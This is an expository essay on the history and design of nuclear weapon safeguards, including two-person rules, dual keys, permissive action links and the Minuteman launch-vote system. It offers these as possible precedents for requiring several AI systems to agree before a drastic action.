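# Two-Person Rules, Dual Keys and Permissive Action Links as Precedents for Shared Control of Catastrophic Capability

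## The nuclear control problem and the three safeguards

States with nuclear weapons have long worried that one person, or one ally, might use a weapon that nobody else wanted used. They have responded with rules, shared keys and coded locks. Advanced AI would raise a similar problem if AI systems could take a drastic step to prevent a catastrophe, such as shutting down a data center by force, and nobody trusted one system to take that step alone. The nuclear safeguards may offer lessons for requiring several systems to agree first.

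The three safeguards distribute control differently. The *two-person rule* divides the execution of an order by requiring two authorized people, each able to spot a wrong act by the other, to be present for any access or action. A *dual key* divides authority between two governments by requiring both to act before anyone can use a weapon. A *permissive action link* (PAL) is a coded lock in or on a nuclear weapon that prevents arming or launch until someone enters the right code. It concentrates authority in whoever holds the code, so it does not by itself create shared control.

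### Always and never

A nuclear weapon is meant to work every time the proper authority orders its use, and at no other time. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* (2017), his testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The weapons must always work when ordered because deterrence depends on it. If an adversary believed that a first strike would leave the American arsenal unusable, it would have a strong reason to strike early in any crisis. The weapons must never be used otherwise because even one detonation that nobody ordered could set off an exchange that threatens civilization. Assurance that the weapons will work when properly ordered is called positive control, and assurance that nobody will use them without a proper order is called negative control. The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted at length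 in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, credits Feaver with the phrase and concludes that political leaders have asked the military commands to do the impossible.

A lock cannot fully guarantee both negative control, which prevents unauthorized use, and positive control, which ensures the weapon works when ordered, because it prevents unauthorized use by adding one more way for the weapon to stay inert. Feaver distinguishes a system that fails safe from one that fails impotent, and the same lock can do both. A missile that will not fire without its code is safe on an ordinary day but impotent if an attack destroys the headquarters that keeps the codes. Elliott (2005), in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, describes the choice as one of where to keep the codes. If one level of command keeps them all, losing that command or its radios could make the whole stockpile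 useless. Handing the codes further down protects against that loss, but more people can then leak or misuse them. Predelegation, which gives commanders authority in advance to use the weapons in stated circumstances, involves a similar tradeoff. It frustrates an enemy who hopes to win by killing the leadership, but it raises the chance that someone confused in battle will fire.

Some measures improve safety with very little loss of readiness, and Feaver thinks earlier generations found several of them. For example, a sensor that keeps a bomb inert until it has fallen a long way does not hinder a crew that intends to drop it.

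Feaver divides the control system into hardware (the locks), software (the rules about who gets the codes) and what he calls wetware (the people). Past reviews found more faults in the rules and the people than in the locks. The tighter the control from above, the more tempted units below are to invent workarounds so that they can still do their jobs, and their superiors may not know about the workarounds. Feaver calls this the paradox of control. If he is right, a safeguard's design is a poor guide to how well it works in practice, and a very strict safeguard may be the one people work around most.

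### The stages of an order

An order to use a nuclear weapon passes through roughly six stages, and the three safeguards act at different ones.

| Stage | What happens | Safeguard at work |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | A national leader chooses to use the weapon | Dual key, where a second government must also consent |
| Transmit | The order travels down the chain of command | None of the three |
| Authenticate | The crew checks that the order is genuine | Two-person rule |
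| Enable | A code unlocks the missile so that it will respond to a launch command | PAL |
| Launch | The crew fires the missile or releases the bomb | Two-person rule |
| Arm | The warhead becomes able to detonate | PAL on some weapons; dual key where another government's custodian holds a vital part |

The sequence varies with the weapon. A crew may have to unlock a bomb before the aircraft takes off, for instance, long before the equivalent of a launch. But the table shows that the safeguards barely affect the step in its first row. In the United States the president alone gives the order, and the two officers in a bunker who compare a code with a sealed copy are checking who sent the message, not whether the order was wise.

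A nuclear weapon can go off wrongly in three different ways. One is an accident, in which nobody has ordered its use. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two four-megaton bombs. According to the National Security Archive (2022), which published the engineers' reports, forces in the breakup pulled the lanyards that connected one bomb to the cockpit, and it went through most of its normal arming sequence as it fell. One switch, still set to "safe", prevented the detonation. Requiring the consent of a second officer or a second government would have made no difference, because nobody was trying to set off the bomb.

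In unauthorized use, a person starts the sequence partway down, at the launch or arming stage, without the decision that should come first. The two-person rule and the PAL exist to prevent this. Elliott distinguishes safety features, which guard against accidents, from control features, which guard against deliberate misuse, but acknowledges that one device often does both. Official usage has been looser. The Department of Defense's definition of an "accident involving nuclear weapons" has included unauthorized launch by American or allied forces if the launch could create a risk of war.

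An authorized order can also be mistaken, as when a leader believes a false warning and commands a strike through the proper channels. In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* listed false alarms alongside mischief as dangers. RAND, the research organization, has since traced how a misreading of events could lead either Russian or American forces to strike, and found that the United States did not appear to have any consistent method for assessing this risk. Every safeguard that tests whether an order is genuine will pass a mistaken order that is properly authorized. The codes match, both officers agree that they match, and the PAL opens. Of the three safeguards, only a dual key offers any protection, and only if the second government has not believed the same false report.

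### Civilian cores, military bombs

The United States divided control of its bombs by statute before it had any of these devices. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the development, manufacture and custody of nuclear weapons to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC was to keep the weapons unless the president directed it to hand them to the armed forces.

The bombs of the period suited this arrangement because their fissile material sat in a removable capsule. Elliott describes how the bomber's crew inserted the capsule on the way to the target and removed it if they turned back; from 1952 a motor-driven screw could move the capsule in and out of bombs that hung under a wing. Without its capsule the weapon was a large conventional explosive, and the Department of Defense (1986) notes that an accidental explosion in that state would not have been nuclear. Keeping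 the capsules separate therefore made the weapons safer, and it also let an institution control them while the military held all the other parts.

The military disliked the arrangement from the start. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) presents the military's case at length and quotes a 1948 memorandum on unity of command. The memorandum argued that where a single function is "controlled by two masters, there is room for failure to act", even without neglect, because confusion over who must do what would be enough. It added that soldiers could not rely on a weapon they had never handled. This is a good argument for positive control, and it applies to any scheme that splits an urgent action between two parties.

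The AEC answered largely on technical grounds. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought the weapons too complicated for the services to maintain. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, doubts that technical concerns were the only reason. The journals of David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, show that he thought the military far too eager to use the bomb and that he also had a new agency's territory to defend. President Truman sided with Lilienthal in July 1948, a month into the Soviet blockade of Berlin. Truman cited public policy, the close tie between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing system and the general world situation.

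The division of bomb parts between the armed forces and the AEC was clearest in 1950. After war broke out in Korea, Truman let the armed forces move bomb assemblies without cores to Britain, to Guam and onto aircraft carriers. The AEC kept the cores in the United States, ready to send by fast transport once the president approved.

This gave quite a lot of protection overseas, since no commander on Guam could make a plutonium core. At home, civilian control rested mostly on law. At one permanent storage site, code-named Baker, the Department of Defense counted eleven AEC employees and about 500 military personnel, some 200 of them guards. By 1951 at least one member of the AEC thought its custody "an empty concept". The eleven employees could not have stopped the military from taking the bombs, but they still gave some protection, because they could have made it impossible to take the bombs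 by mistake or unnoticed.

### How sealed weapons and rapid alert ended the division

Wellerstein describes civilian custody ending through a long series of small decisions. In April 1951 Truman agreed to transfer a small number of complete weapons to the military for Guam, without first consulting the AEC. In June 1953 President Eisenhower released enough cores to match the assemblies already on carriers and at bases where the United States needed no other country's permission. From 1955 the AEC kept custody of weapons sent to the forces only if their yields exceeded 600 kilotons, and its civilian custodians had to travel with the capsules on ships and aircraft.

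The constant complaint was that the procedure was too slow. A practice alert in June 1955 exposed serious delays in authorizing transfers and notifying the custodians. In a letter of April 1956, Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, explained that ground crews had to install the capsule in the insertion mechanism before they loaded a high-yield bomb. If they loaded the aircraft first and the president approved the transfer afterwards, they had to unload the bomb, fit the capsule and reload it. An aircraft that fled a threatened base with an incomplete weapon would have to land somewhere before it could attack.

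The AEC gave up custody in stages. In 1956 it accepted a procedure under which all its finished weapons would pass to the military automatically in a defense emergency, which certain commanders could declare themselves. By February 1957 military officers were acting as the AEC's custodians wherever the forces held high-yield weapons. The two institutions were still formally separate, but the AEC now acted through the military's officers, and it is hard to see what independent check remained. Eisenhower ordered the transfer of these last dispersed weapons in February 1959. By Wellerstein's figures, the AEC held all but a few dozen of roughly 1,000 bombs when Eisenhower took office in 1953, and the military held 90 percent of some 18,000 when he left in 1961.

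Changes in weapon design also helped end civilian custody. Elliott dates the end of separable capsules to 1957, after which American weapons came sealed, with the fissile material permanently inside a shell of high explosive. Civilians could no longer keep the core in a separate building. Sealed weapons also suited forces that had to react within minutes, such as bombers on airborne alert. But Wellerstein points out that designers could have kept the cores separable if civilian custody had still been the priority, so the sealed designs were partly a result of the move away from civilian custody as well as a cause.

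Once the weapons were sealed, they needed another form of protection against misuse. In *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, an October 1958 study for RAND, Fred Iklé recommended putting locks on the weapons themselves and making more use of environmental sensors. These sensors prevent detonation until the weapon has gone through the physical sequence of a real attack, such as the right spin or change of altitude. A sensor helps if a bomb falls off a truck, but Elliott notes that it won't stop someone who launches the weapon in the expected way. A lock is meant to stop that person. It also means that having a weapon is no longer enough to use it, since soldiers can guard, move and load a complete weapon without being able to set it off.

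Iklé later recalled, in a passage reproduced in *Nuclear Explosion*, that American weapons had no safety locks until 1957 and that one man alone could sometimes have caused a detonation. Elliott, however, describes mechanical combination locks on most early weapons. The disagreement may matter less than it seems, because those locks allowed unlimited attempts, so a patient thief would have opened them.

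Engineers at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, took up the same problem. According to the National Security Archive, their 1961 report named four hazards: spontaneous equipment malfunction, equipment failure caused by the surroundings, accidental human action and deliberate unauthorized action. The last had become pressing because allied forces were about to train with American weapons on their own soil. William Stevens, who finished the report, worried that the training manuals were detailed enough to show a bad actor how the weapons worked, and wanted fewer copies with less detail. The report also recommended coded controls and a "two-man rule" under which no one would have access to a weapon alone.

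## The two-person rule

When Sandia's engineers recommended a "two-man rule" in 1961, the American bomber force already followed one out of habit. The US Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961), a review of the new Minuteman missile, describes a "rule of thumb" that put two people on almost every operation. The Air Force has since made the habit a formal requirement called the two-person concept. The US Air Force's *DAFI 91-101* (2020), a general instruction on nuclear weapon safety, requires each team member to be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". Each must also know the safety requirements of the task, have completed the training, be currently certified as reliable and be assigned to that particular job.

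The second person adds very little unless they can detect a wrong act. A cook standing beside a technician at an open warhead would make two people, but could not tell maintenance from sabotage. A qualified member who spots a wrong act must step in at once to stop it, and must report it.

### No-lone zones, seals and screening

The Air Force applies the rule through no-lone zones, which are areas around a weapon or critical component where at least two qualified people must be present. Signs mark the zone only on the inside of the entrance, since a sign on the outer wall would show passers-by where to look. A lone person in the zone violates the rule as soon as they have had the opportunity to tamper with something, even if they touched nothing. But a member of a larger team may use a lavatory inside the zone, out of everyone's sight, if the room gives no access to the weapon and the others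 know where their colleague is.

Several smaller provisions prevent teams from meeting the rule in name only. The guard who controls the entrance cannot count as the second person for someone inside. Two people who hold only interim certifications cannot form a team. An unqualified repairman may come in, but a full two-person team has to escort him and understand his work well enough to notice if he does something wrong. The Air Force also bars people from any team that could reach a weapon if they have "Sigma 14" access, which covers information on how to defeat a weapon's safeguards.

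Single-seat aircraft leave a gap in the two-person rule that is hard to close, because the pilot of a nuclear-armed one is alone with the weapon in flight. The instruction deals with this only by requiring that the pilot hold more than an interim certification.

The US Air Force's claim about what the rule achieves has become more modest and easier to defend. *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) gave the purpose as making sure that a lone individual "cannot perform an incorrect act". By 2020 the purpose was to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act.

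A broken seal warns the next crew that somebody may have opened the equipment while nobody was watching it. One kind of seal is a soft metal slug that a technician crimps with a die to leave a distinctive mark, and another locks permanently and carries a serial number. Neither is strong enough to keep anyone out. Two people must install each seal, and the 2013 instruction required someone other than the installers to keep the unused seals and dies, so that a saboteur could not simply replace a seal he had broken. In missile control centers, under the US Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), a two-person team inspects the seals at every crew change, or every 24 hours if there is no change. If the seals on an item are in doubt, two people must keep it under continuous control until somebody restores the seals.

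Personnel screening is meant to keep unreliable people off the team. University of Arkansas Press' *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* describes the process for Minuteman crews. Candidates underwent a background investigation for a Top Secret clearance, and reviewers checked their personal histories for signs of instability or dishonesty. Officers could lose their certification at any time because of a death in the family, bad debts, trouble at home or a prescription that causes drowsiness, and they stayed off duty until a commander recertified them. Clinics stamped the medical records of crew members and their families so that doctors would know to report relevant treatments. Everyone in the program also had to report worrying behavior in colleagues. The Air Force did not hold temporary suspensions against officers, which presumably made people more willing to admit to problems.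 It also dismissed commanders who ran the program badly.

Screening of this kind detects debts and illness more easily than the boredom and resentment that the job produced. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile* history reports a complaint from 1963 that the Air Force needed stable, intelligent officers, but that intelligent officers soon tired of sitting in an underground capsule. The Fletcher committee shared this worry, noting that a professional officer might think the post could only hurt his career, since "the well done job is doing nothing", and that nobody knew much about how people behave after long confinement in such a place. It considered the launch crews the least predictable part of the system.

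### From the message to the keys

A Minuteman crew consisted of a commander and a deputy, who controlled missiles in distant silos from an underground launch control center. Their part in a launch began with an alarm and a coded message over a loudspeaker. The crew copied the message onto the template for its type and checked that every part was present and in the right format. If part of the message was garbled, they could ask another control center to repeat it.

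The crew then had to check that the message was genuine by comparing parts of it with a sealed authenticator, a document containing code values that nobody was allowed to see before use. Damage to its container immediately voided the document. Both officers have to make the comparison, and under the 2023 rules neither may start on a launch command until both have authenticated the order.

The authenticators and the two launch keys sat in a small red steel safe. At the start of each shift, the incoming crew secured it with two combination locks, one belonging to each officer, so that neither could open it alone. Accounts differ slightly on when the crew opened the safe during a launch. In the National Museum of the US Air Force's *Launching Missiles*, the crew verifies the message before unlocking the safe to get the keys. The University of Arkansas Press account places the authentication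 documents in the safe too, in which case the crew would have had to open it before finishing verification.

Each officer inserted a key in his or her own console and strapped into a chair in case of a nearby explosion. The commander called out the codes, and the deputy repeated them one by one. Then they turned their keys together. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* explains that the two switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both. The missiles would launch immediately only if another control center or an airborne command post also sent a launch command. The whole sequence took less than five minutes.

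The distance between the switches is the only part of this procedure that does not depend on anyone's good conduct. An officer can lend a colleague a combination or sign for an inspection that never took place, but he cannot reach both switches when they are 12 feet apart. Titan II, an older and larger missile, used the same arrangement, which *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) gives as an example of a regulation built into the equipment.

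Current rules let one officer in the crew sleep during a quiet shift, but both must be awake and able to detect a wrong act whenever the authenticator safe is open, the blast door is unsecured, a seal is in doubt or a visitor is present. The visitor rule has an exception for a few senior commanders, but even a wing commander qualifies only if he has never had access to the Air Force's studies of how someone might launch a missile without authorization.

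### How a submarine differs

On an American ballistic missile submarine, the captain and the executive officer, the second in command, must both agree that a launch order is valid and then jointly authorize the launch. The weapons officer must also confirm it. Several crew members hold keys, and each can access only his or her own. Some keys are in safes that nobody aboard can open until the combination arrives with the launch order.

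Many more people than these three take part. Sailors in different compartments have to bring the submarine to launch depth, hold it steady and prepare the missiles. A captain who wanted to launch without an order would therefore have to deceive or recruit much of the crew, whereas a rogue missile officer ashore needs only one colleague. The sailors would make a secret launch difficult, but most of them see only their own task and act on the captain's word. They are poorly placed to judge whether an order the captain announces is real, so there are somewhat fewer independent checks than people involved.

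### What a second person can stop

The rule works best against one person who acts alone. A disloyal officer cannot turn both keys, and if an officer is having a breakdown, a colleague in the room can notice. Carelessness is probably the most common problem. When a technician skips a step, the person beside him knows the procedure and can catch the mistake. Most of the rule's value over the decades may have come from small corrections that nobody recorded.

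The two-person rule offers no protection if the two people agree to do wrong. The Fletcher committee admitted that nobody knew how likely collusion was. It also doubted that two people's failures were independent when both lived in the same conditions, and observed that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers came "in spurts". Two people might have been enough for a bomber, but a Minuteman squadron had 50 missiles that could all launch at once, and the committee suggested that this called for more than two. The Air Force has since required more than two people in at least one situation. Its *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) applied when a squadron was down to a single control center and that center received live launch panels in a crisis. Two full crews then had to be on duty inside the center, and both had to authenticate the order.

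The committee also found that the rule did not yet cover maintenance at the silos, where one person could get at the decoders and learn the launch codes. Given enough time, that person could have produced the two commands needed to fire the entire squadron, bypassing the two officers who watched each other in the control center miles away. The committee wanted several guards to accompany every maintenance team, so that at least three people would have to conspire, and it wanted equipment that would erase its codes when anyone opened it.

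In coercion, unlike collusion, the second person objects but turns the key anyway. To prevent this, the committee proposed "a simple barrier" that would keep the launch officers from seeing each other during a launch. Its engineers thought a plain wall would be enough. Missile officers of the period wore pistols, and a wall would make it harder for one to threaten the other while both had a hand on a key. It would also block nods and impatient looks, making each officer's decision slightly more independent.

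The wall would have taken away each officer's ability to see the other's wrong acts, which the rule depends on for the rest of the shift. This may be why the committee wanted the barrier only for the launch itself. Open sight lines help during months of routine, when the danger is that one person tampers with something unobserved, but they make it easier for one person to force or sway the other, which is the danger in the last minute before a launch. Under the Minuteman II procedure, by contrast, the two officers called codes to each other across one room.

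Deference to rank can make an officer comply, just as a pistol can. A newly qualified officer started as deputy to an experienced commander, and the Air Force usually kept the two together so they would learn to work smoothly. That helps positive control, since a practiced pair is faster and makes fewer mistakes. But it also means that the officer whose refusal matters most is often the junior one, sitting next to the commander who trained him.

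A second officer also doesn't help with an error that both officers share, because both read the same message and compare it with the same document. The University of Arkansas Press account quotes an old maxim among crews that if the site's cook brings down a launch message with your lunch, and it authenticates, you act on it. The maxim is right that the code, not the messenger, proves the order genuine. But crews drilled until their responses were automatic, so a mistaken order from the president would have got past two officers as easily as one.

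### Lapses

Daniel Ellsberg studied nuclear command in the Pacific around 1960 as a RAND analyst. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he recalls that command posts were supposed to have two officers on duty, neither of whom could authenticate an order alone. Duty officers told him they had found ways for one man to do it if the other was away. They were afraid of failing to pass on a real order, so they gave up negative control to protect positive control. This is close to what Feaver means by the paradox of control.

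Ellsberg also visited Kunsan, in South Korea, where a major commanded a small force of single-seat fighter-bombers with one thermonuclear weapon each. The pilots were to fly to a holding point and turn back unless they received a further order. The major thought that all of them, or at least most, would come back if they heard nothing. According to a review for the Independent Institute, Ellsberg concluded that people at many levels could have started a nuclear strike without the president. His evidence is largely his own recollection, since he lost the documents he had copied. But the review notes that he also drew on notes, interviews and records released later, and a conscientious officer might well invent the workarounds he describes.

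On 29 and 30 August 2007, crews mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota and flew them to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. They were supposed to be moving twelve missiles without warheads, which the Air Force would retire at Barksdale, but six of the twelve still had their nuclear warheads. The handlers who took the missiles out of storage failed to check them properly, and so did the teams that moved and loaded them. A navigator then inspected the missiles under only one wing, and none of those had warheads. The bomber stood overnight at Minot and for hours more at Barksdale before a ground crew noticed the weapons, which had been missing for about a day and a half without anyone knowing.

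The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* points out that in most past incidents, only one or two of the several failures needed for a disaster occurred. At Minot a whole series of checks failed because everyone believed the missiles were unarmed. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or false belief defeats several safeguards at once. The two-person rule lapsed for the same reason, since people enforce a no-lone zone only around a weapon they know to be nuclear. A detonation was never likely, but for many hours six warheads had none of the protection that the rule is supposed to guarantee.

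In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been cheating on proficiency tests, partly by texting each other the answers. Representative Jackie Speier put the number of officers involved at over 90 in a June 2015 hearing, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Update on Findings and Recommendations of the 2014 Department of Defense Nuclear Enterprise Review* (2016). She feared that such cheating had been common for years, perhaps decades.

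Cheating on written tests affects the two-person rule more directly than the six missing warheads did. Crews took tests on launch procedures at least once a month, and these tests are one of the main ways the Air Force knows that each officer could catch the other's mistake. If two officers pass with the same borrowed answers, they may share the same gaps in knowledge, and neither will notice the other's mistakes there. Dozens of officers cheated together for some time, though all had passed the reliability screening and had a duty to report misconduct by colleagues. Sharing test answers is very far from launching a missile, but it is evidence that people whose job is to watch each other can collude when a violation seems harmless and everyone benefits.

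### The submarine B-59

The best-known case in which a colleague may have stopped the use of a nuclear weapon is Soviet, and the witnesses disagree about what happened. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union sent four diesel submarines toward Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo as well as conventional ones. On 27 October American warships found one of them, B-59, and dropped small practice charges to make it surface. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, its batteries were running down and the heat inside was severe.

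Vadim Orlov, who led a radio intelligence team aboard, later gave the account that made the story famous. Orlov said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun above them and ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo. After talking with Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and Ivan Maslennikov, the boat's political officer, Savitsky calmed down and decided to surface.

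Orlov did not describe a formal vote in this conversation. Popular retellings added one, in which three officers had to consent and Arkhipov alone refused. Other officers from the submarines doubted that Savitsky had given the order, and the surviving commanders remembered their instructions about the torpedo differently.

In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov said the greatest danger came later, after B-59 had surfaced at night. American aircraft flew low over the submarine with searchlights and fired their guns close by. The light blinded the men on the bridge, and Arkhipov thought a captain in that position could easily have taken it for an attack, dived and fired back. He did not claim to have vetoed anything. Gary Slaughter, an officer on the American destroyer *Cony*, also remembered the crisis happening on the surface. He recalled that the submarine turned as if to aim its torpedoes, and that its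 crew relaxed after *Cony* signaled an apology for the aircraft's behavior.

The accounts therefore conflict on when the dangerous moment came, whether anyone ordered the nuclear torpedo readied, and whether Savitsky needed Arkhipov's consent. They are consistent with Arkhipov having been a steadying influence, but the case for anything stronger rests mainly on Orlov. If Orlov was right, Arkhipov's position may have mattered as much as his temperament. He held the same rank as Savitsky and a senior post in the brigade, so he could argue with the captain in a way that a junior officer probably could not.

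## Launch votes and vetoes in the Minuteman force

The two-person rule cannot stop a crew whose two officers agree on a wrongful launch, so Minuteman's designers added a check between crews. When a crew turned its keys, it sent a launch vote rather than firing missiles directly. Crews in other centers miles away could add their own votes or suspend the first crew's vote.

The Fletcher committee examined this arrangement in the summer of 1961, about a year before the first missiles were due to go on alert. Some civilians in the Pentagon were already worried about it. John Rubel, then an assistant director of research and engineering at the Department of Defense, had written to the Air Force about Minuteman in November 1960. His *Doomsday Delayed* recounts how a few defense officials learned of launch arrangements that might have allowed tens or even hundreds of missiles to be launched by accident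 or without authority. The committee's three-volume *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (U.S. Air Force, 1961) describes a voting system that protected fairly well against one wrong vote but very little against a second.

### Five centers and fifty missiles

A Minuteman squadron had five control centers and fifty missiles, each in its own silo. Each center was responsible for ten silos and monitored their condition, but any center could send a launch command to the whole squadron. Buried cables ran from each center to its ten silos, and from each silo to its neighbors and several other relay points. The silos passed on every launch and inhibit command they received, so a valid command entered anywhere could reach all fifty missiles even if an attack cut many of the cables.

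This made the network hard to destroy, but it also raised the stakes of each vote. As first designed, a squadron could only fire all fifty of its missiles, either together or in a "ripple" in which missiles waited for preset delays of up to half an hour. The Air Force also wanted each missile to be able to launch within two minutes of the crews receiving the order, which left the centers little time to consult one another. The committee at first thought this haste made it easier for an impetuous officer to cause a launch, though it accepted that missiles still in their silos might not survive an attack.

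Equipment in each silo counted the votes. It read the address of the center that sent a launch command and then rejected further launch commands from that center, so a crew could not vote twice by turning its keys again.

After one center voted to launch, any other center could send an inhibit command, which put the missiles on hold. If a second center then voted to launch, the countdown began despite the inhibit. If an attack left only one center, that center could launch the squadron alone after a six-hour delay.

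The inhibit command guarded against the two officers in one center sending a launch command through confusion or disloyalty. It could only suspend a launch because a permanent inhibit would have let one enemy agent keep a squadron of fifty missiles in the ground, as John Bower, a RAND analyst, explained in a study that the committee reprinted in part. The planned force of 600 missiles came to twelve squadrons, so twelve well-placed agents could have disabled all of it.

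By the logic Bower described, two centers could therefore launch over the objections of the other three. The designers were relying on a real order to produce a second vote quickly, since all five centers received the alert messages directly, whereas a wrongful launch needed two crews to go wrong. Without that difference, the arrangement looks lopsided if the main fear is a wrongful launch.

The six-hour rule allowed a launch on one vote in case an enemy destroyed four of the five centers. If two votes had always been necessary, the last center could not have launched any missiles that survived. The delay gave the other crews, if they were still alive, time to inhibit the launch. After six hours without an objection, the launch would have gone ahead as if no other crew had survived, although crews that were alive but cut off from the network could not have objected either.

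### How one mistake primed the squadron

Suppose the crew of center A sends a launch command by mistake at noon. The crew of center B sees the command, knows of no launch order and inhibits it, which puts all fifty missiles on hold. But the equipment in the silos keeps A's vote. It needs only one more launch command from a different center, and B's inhibit cannot block that one. If the crew of center C also sends a launch command by mistake at six o'clock, all fifty missiles launch.

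The committee described a squadron in this state as primed, or "cocked". B had followed the rules exactly, yet the squadron was less safe than it had been that morning, when a launch would have taken two wrong votes. The designers presumably imagined two crews reaching the same conclusion at about the same time, but their equipment counted two mistaken votes as agreement even if they were unrelated and cast hours or days apart.

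To return the squadron to normal, someone had to reset every silo in person. If visiting all fifty took a week, the period in which a second mistake could happen would have been about two thousand times as long as if A's vote had lapsed after five minutes.

Even that comparison overrates the original design, because it assumes that the crews would be as calm after the first mistake as before it. The committee expected that after a launch command and an inhibit, the officers would believe a real emergency had begun and would be "quite trigger happy". One crew might act on any message that sounded urgent, without waiting for a proper order. A deranged officer would still have needed the colleague in the same room, but would no longer have needed a second center.

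Some crews might not have known that the squadron was primed. The committee's engineers found that the equipment did not reliably show this at every center. The crew of C could therefore have believed its vote was first and that another center would have plenty of time to inhibit it.

### Ways around the vote

The silos counted messages and could identify the center that sent each one only by the message's contents. The equipment therefore could not distinguish two crews from someone forging launch commands from two centers. This is why the committee worried so much about a maintenance worker who could learn the launch codes at a silo. The ten officers on duty in the five centers could not have stopped that person's launch by inhibiting it.

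Bower thought that an outsider might also get into the network. The cables crossed an area too large for guards to cover, and he saw no reason why agents could not build an underground room beside one and experiment with their own transmissions. The silos could detect some such attempts. If a line carried the signal that normally opened a message, but no valid message followed in the next twenty, the silo stored a warning. The warning stayed in the silo until a maintenance crew next came by, and Bower wanted the equipment to report it to the control centers at once.

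The engineers were also concerned that a stray electrical signal alone might launch a missile. The last check in each silo was a mechanical decoder, a wheel that moved forward one step for each correct digit of an 18-digit binary code and returned to the start at the first wrong one. It could test roughly ten codes a second. There are 262,144 codes of that length, and the engineers estimated that a random signal would probably find the right one in about fifteen hours. The signal would have needed a strong current, but they did not think that particularly unlikely, given how power supplies fail. They proposed making the decoder wait at least a minute after a wrong code before testing another. By simple proportion, this would have turned fifteen hours into about a year.

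The Air Force's missile developers had set extremely small limits for the probability of a false launch. The committee gave these numbers little weight because it thought the chance that the analysts had overlooked the worst kind of failure was much larger than the probabilities they quoted. This seems right, since nobody had calculated a probability for a primed squadron or a trigger-happy crew. The committee's engineers added that the only really effective test of the system would be 600 armed missiles in their silos. They rated the original design unsatisfactory against the accidental launch of one missile and marginal against the launch of a whole squadron.

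The committee was especially concerned about the months between the activation of a squadron's first missile and its fiftieth, when several of the squadron's safety rules would not work. It called this period "extremely dangerous".

### Expiring votes and a separate enable channel

Bower and engineers at Boeing had arrived at similar plans for a new system, which would remove the inhibit command and make each launch command expire. In the version that the committee compared with the alternatives, the silos would return to normal five minutes after a single launch vote unless a second center had voted by then. The time limit would have eliminated the primed state, and removing the inhibit command would have prevented an enemy agent from using it to hold up a real launch. Crews could also have selected missiles by target, so a wrong vote would no longer have involved all fifty.

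If every lone vote expired, a sole surviving center could never launch, so Bower proposed a coded roll call. The survivor would ask all the other centers to report, and if none replied, the silos would accept its next launch command without a second vote. This would have ended the six-hour wait. The Air Force would have kept the roll-call messages for wartime, so that nobody could learn them beforehand by listening to the cables. The plan would also have allowed a squadron split up by an attack to go on fighting. But a disloyal crew might have tried to isolate itself with a few silos by cutting cables, so that its own vote would be enough to launch, though the number of alternative routes would have made this laborious.

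The Boeing and Bower system would have changed almost every part of Minuteman and would not have been ready until the fifth wing (a wing is a group of three squadrons). The committee also judged that it improved safety only slightly, and recommended a quicker remedy that kept the original launch network and added a separate means of enabling the missiles. An inhibited squadron would reset itself after a short delay, and until then an indicator would show the centers that it was primed. The committee still insisted that no officer should be able to inhibit a launch permanently.

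Under this plan, each center would have ten enable switches, one for each of its own missiles, in an enclosure that opened only when the crew set a four-letter code word on its dials. A steady tone, sent over a network separate from the one for launch commands, would keep each missile disabled. While the tone lasted, the silo could not open its door or ignite the missile's first stage, and it would relay launch commands to other silos without recording them as votes. Crews could also use the switches to interrupt a ripple, for example if they learned that the first missile had launched by accident.

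In the case of centers A, B and C, a mistaken crew at A would probably have enabled its own ten missiles before voting. The other forty, which their own centers had left disabled, would not have stored the vote. Assuming every other part of the system worked, the remedies would have changed the outcome as follows.

| Arrangement | After A's mistaken vote | After C's mistaken vote some hours later |
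|---|---|---|
| Original rules, with B inhibiting | Fifty missiles on hold, each with one vote stored | All fifty launch |
| Launch commands that expire | A's vote lapses after five minutes | C's vote lapses too |
| Separate enable channel, no automatic reset | At most A's ten missiles have stored the vote | At most ten launch |
| Separate enable channel with automatic reset | A's vote clears after B inhibits and a short delay passes | C's vote counts as a first vote, which another center can inhibit |

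The enable switches gave each center something close to a veto over its own ten missiles, since a crew could leave them disabled. The design limited this power in wartime by making the missiles enable themselves if the tone stopped, so a destroyed center could not hold them back. Its engineers chose this because one explosion could otherwise have cut the cables from a center and left ten missiles useless. This again put positive control ahead of negative control, because a saboteur could remove the new safeguard by cutting the right cable.

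### The officer beside the silo

The committee had first considered a more drastic version, with one or more officers in a protected room next to every silo. Each missile would have stayed disabled until the officer there threw a switch. Two such officers could have authenticated the launch order for themselves, then called the control center to confirm that they had understood it. They would have been true additional keyholders, in a different place from the launch crew and with their own copy of the order.

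The Air Force's Ballistic Systems Division, which was developing the missile, had three objections to posting officers at the silos. Staffing 600 silos day and night would roughly double the operating cost over five years. The officers would be difficult to protect against a nuclear blast. And if everyone knew that an officer at the silo had to enable the missile, people would relax the precautions in the rest of the system.

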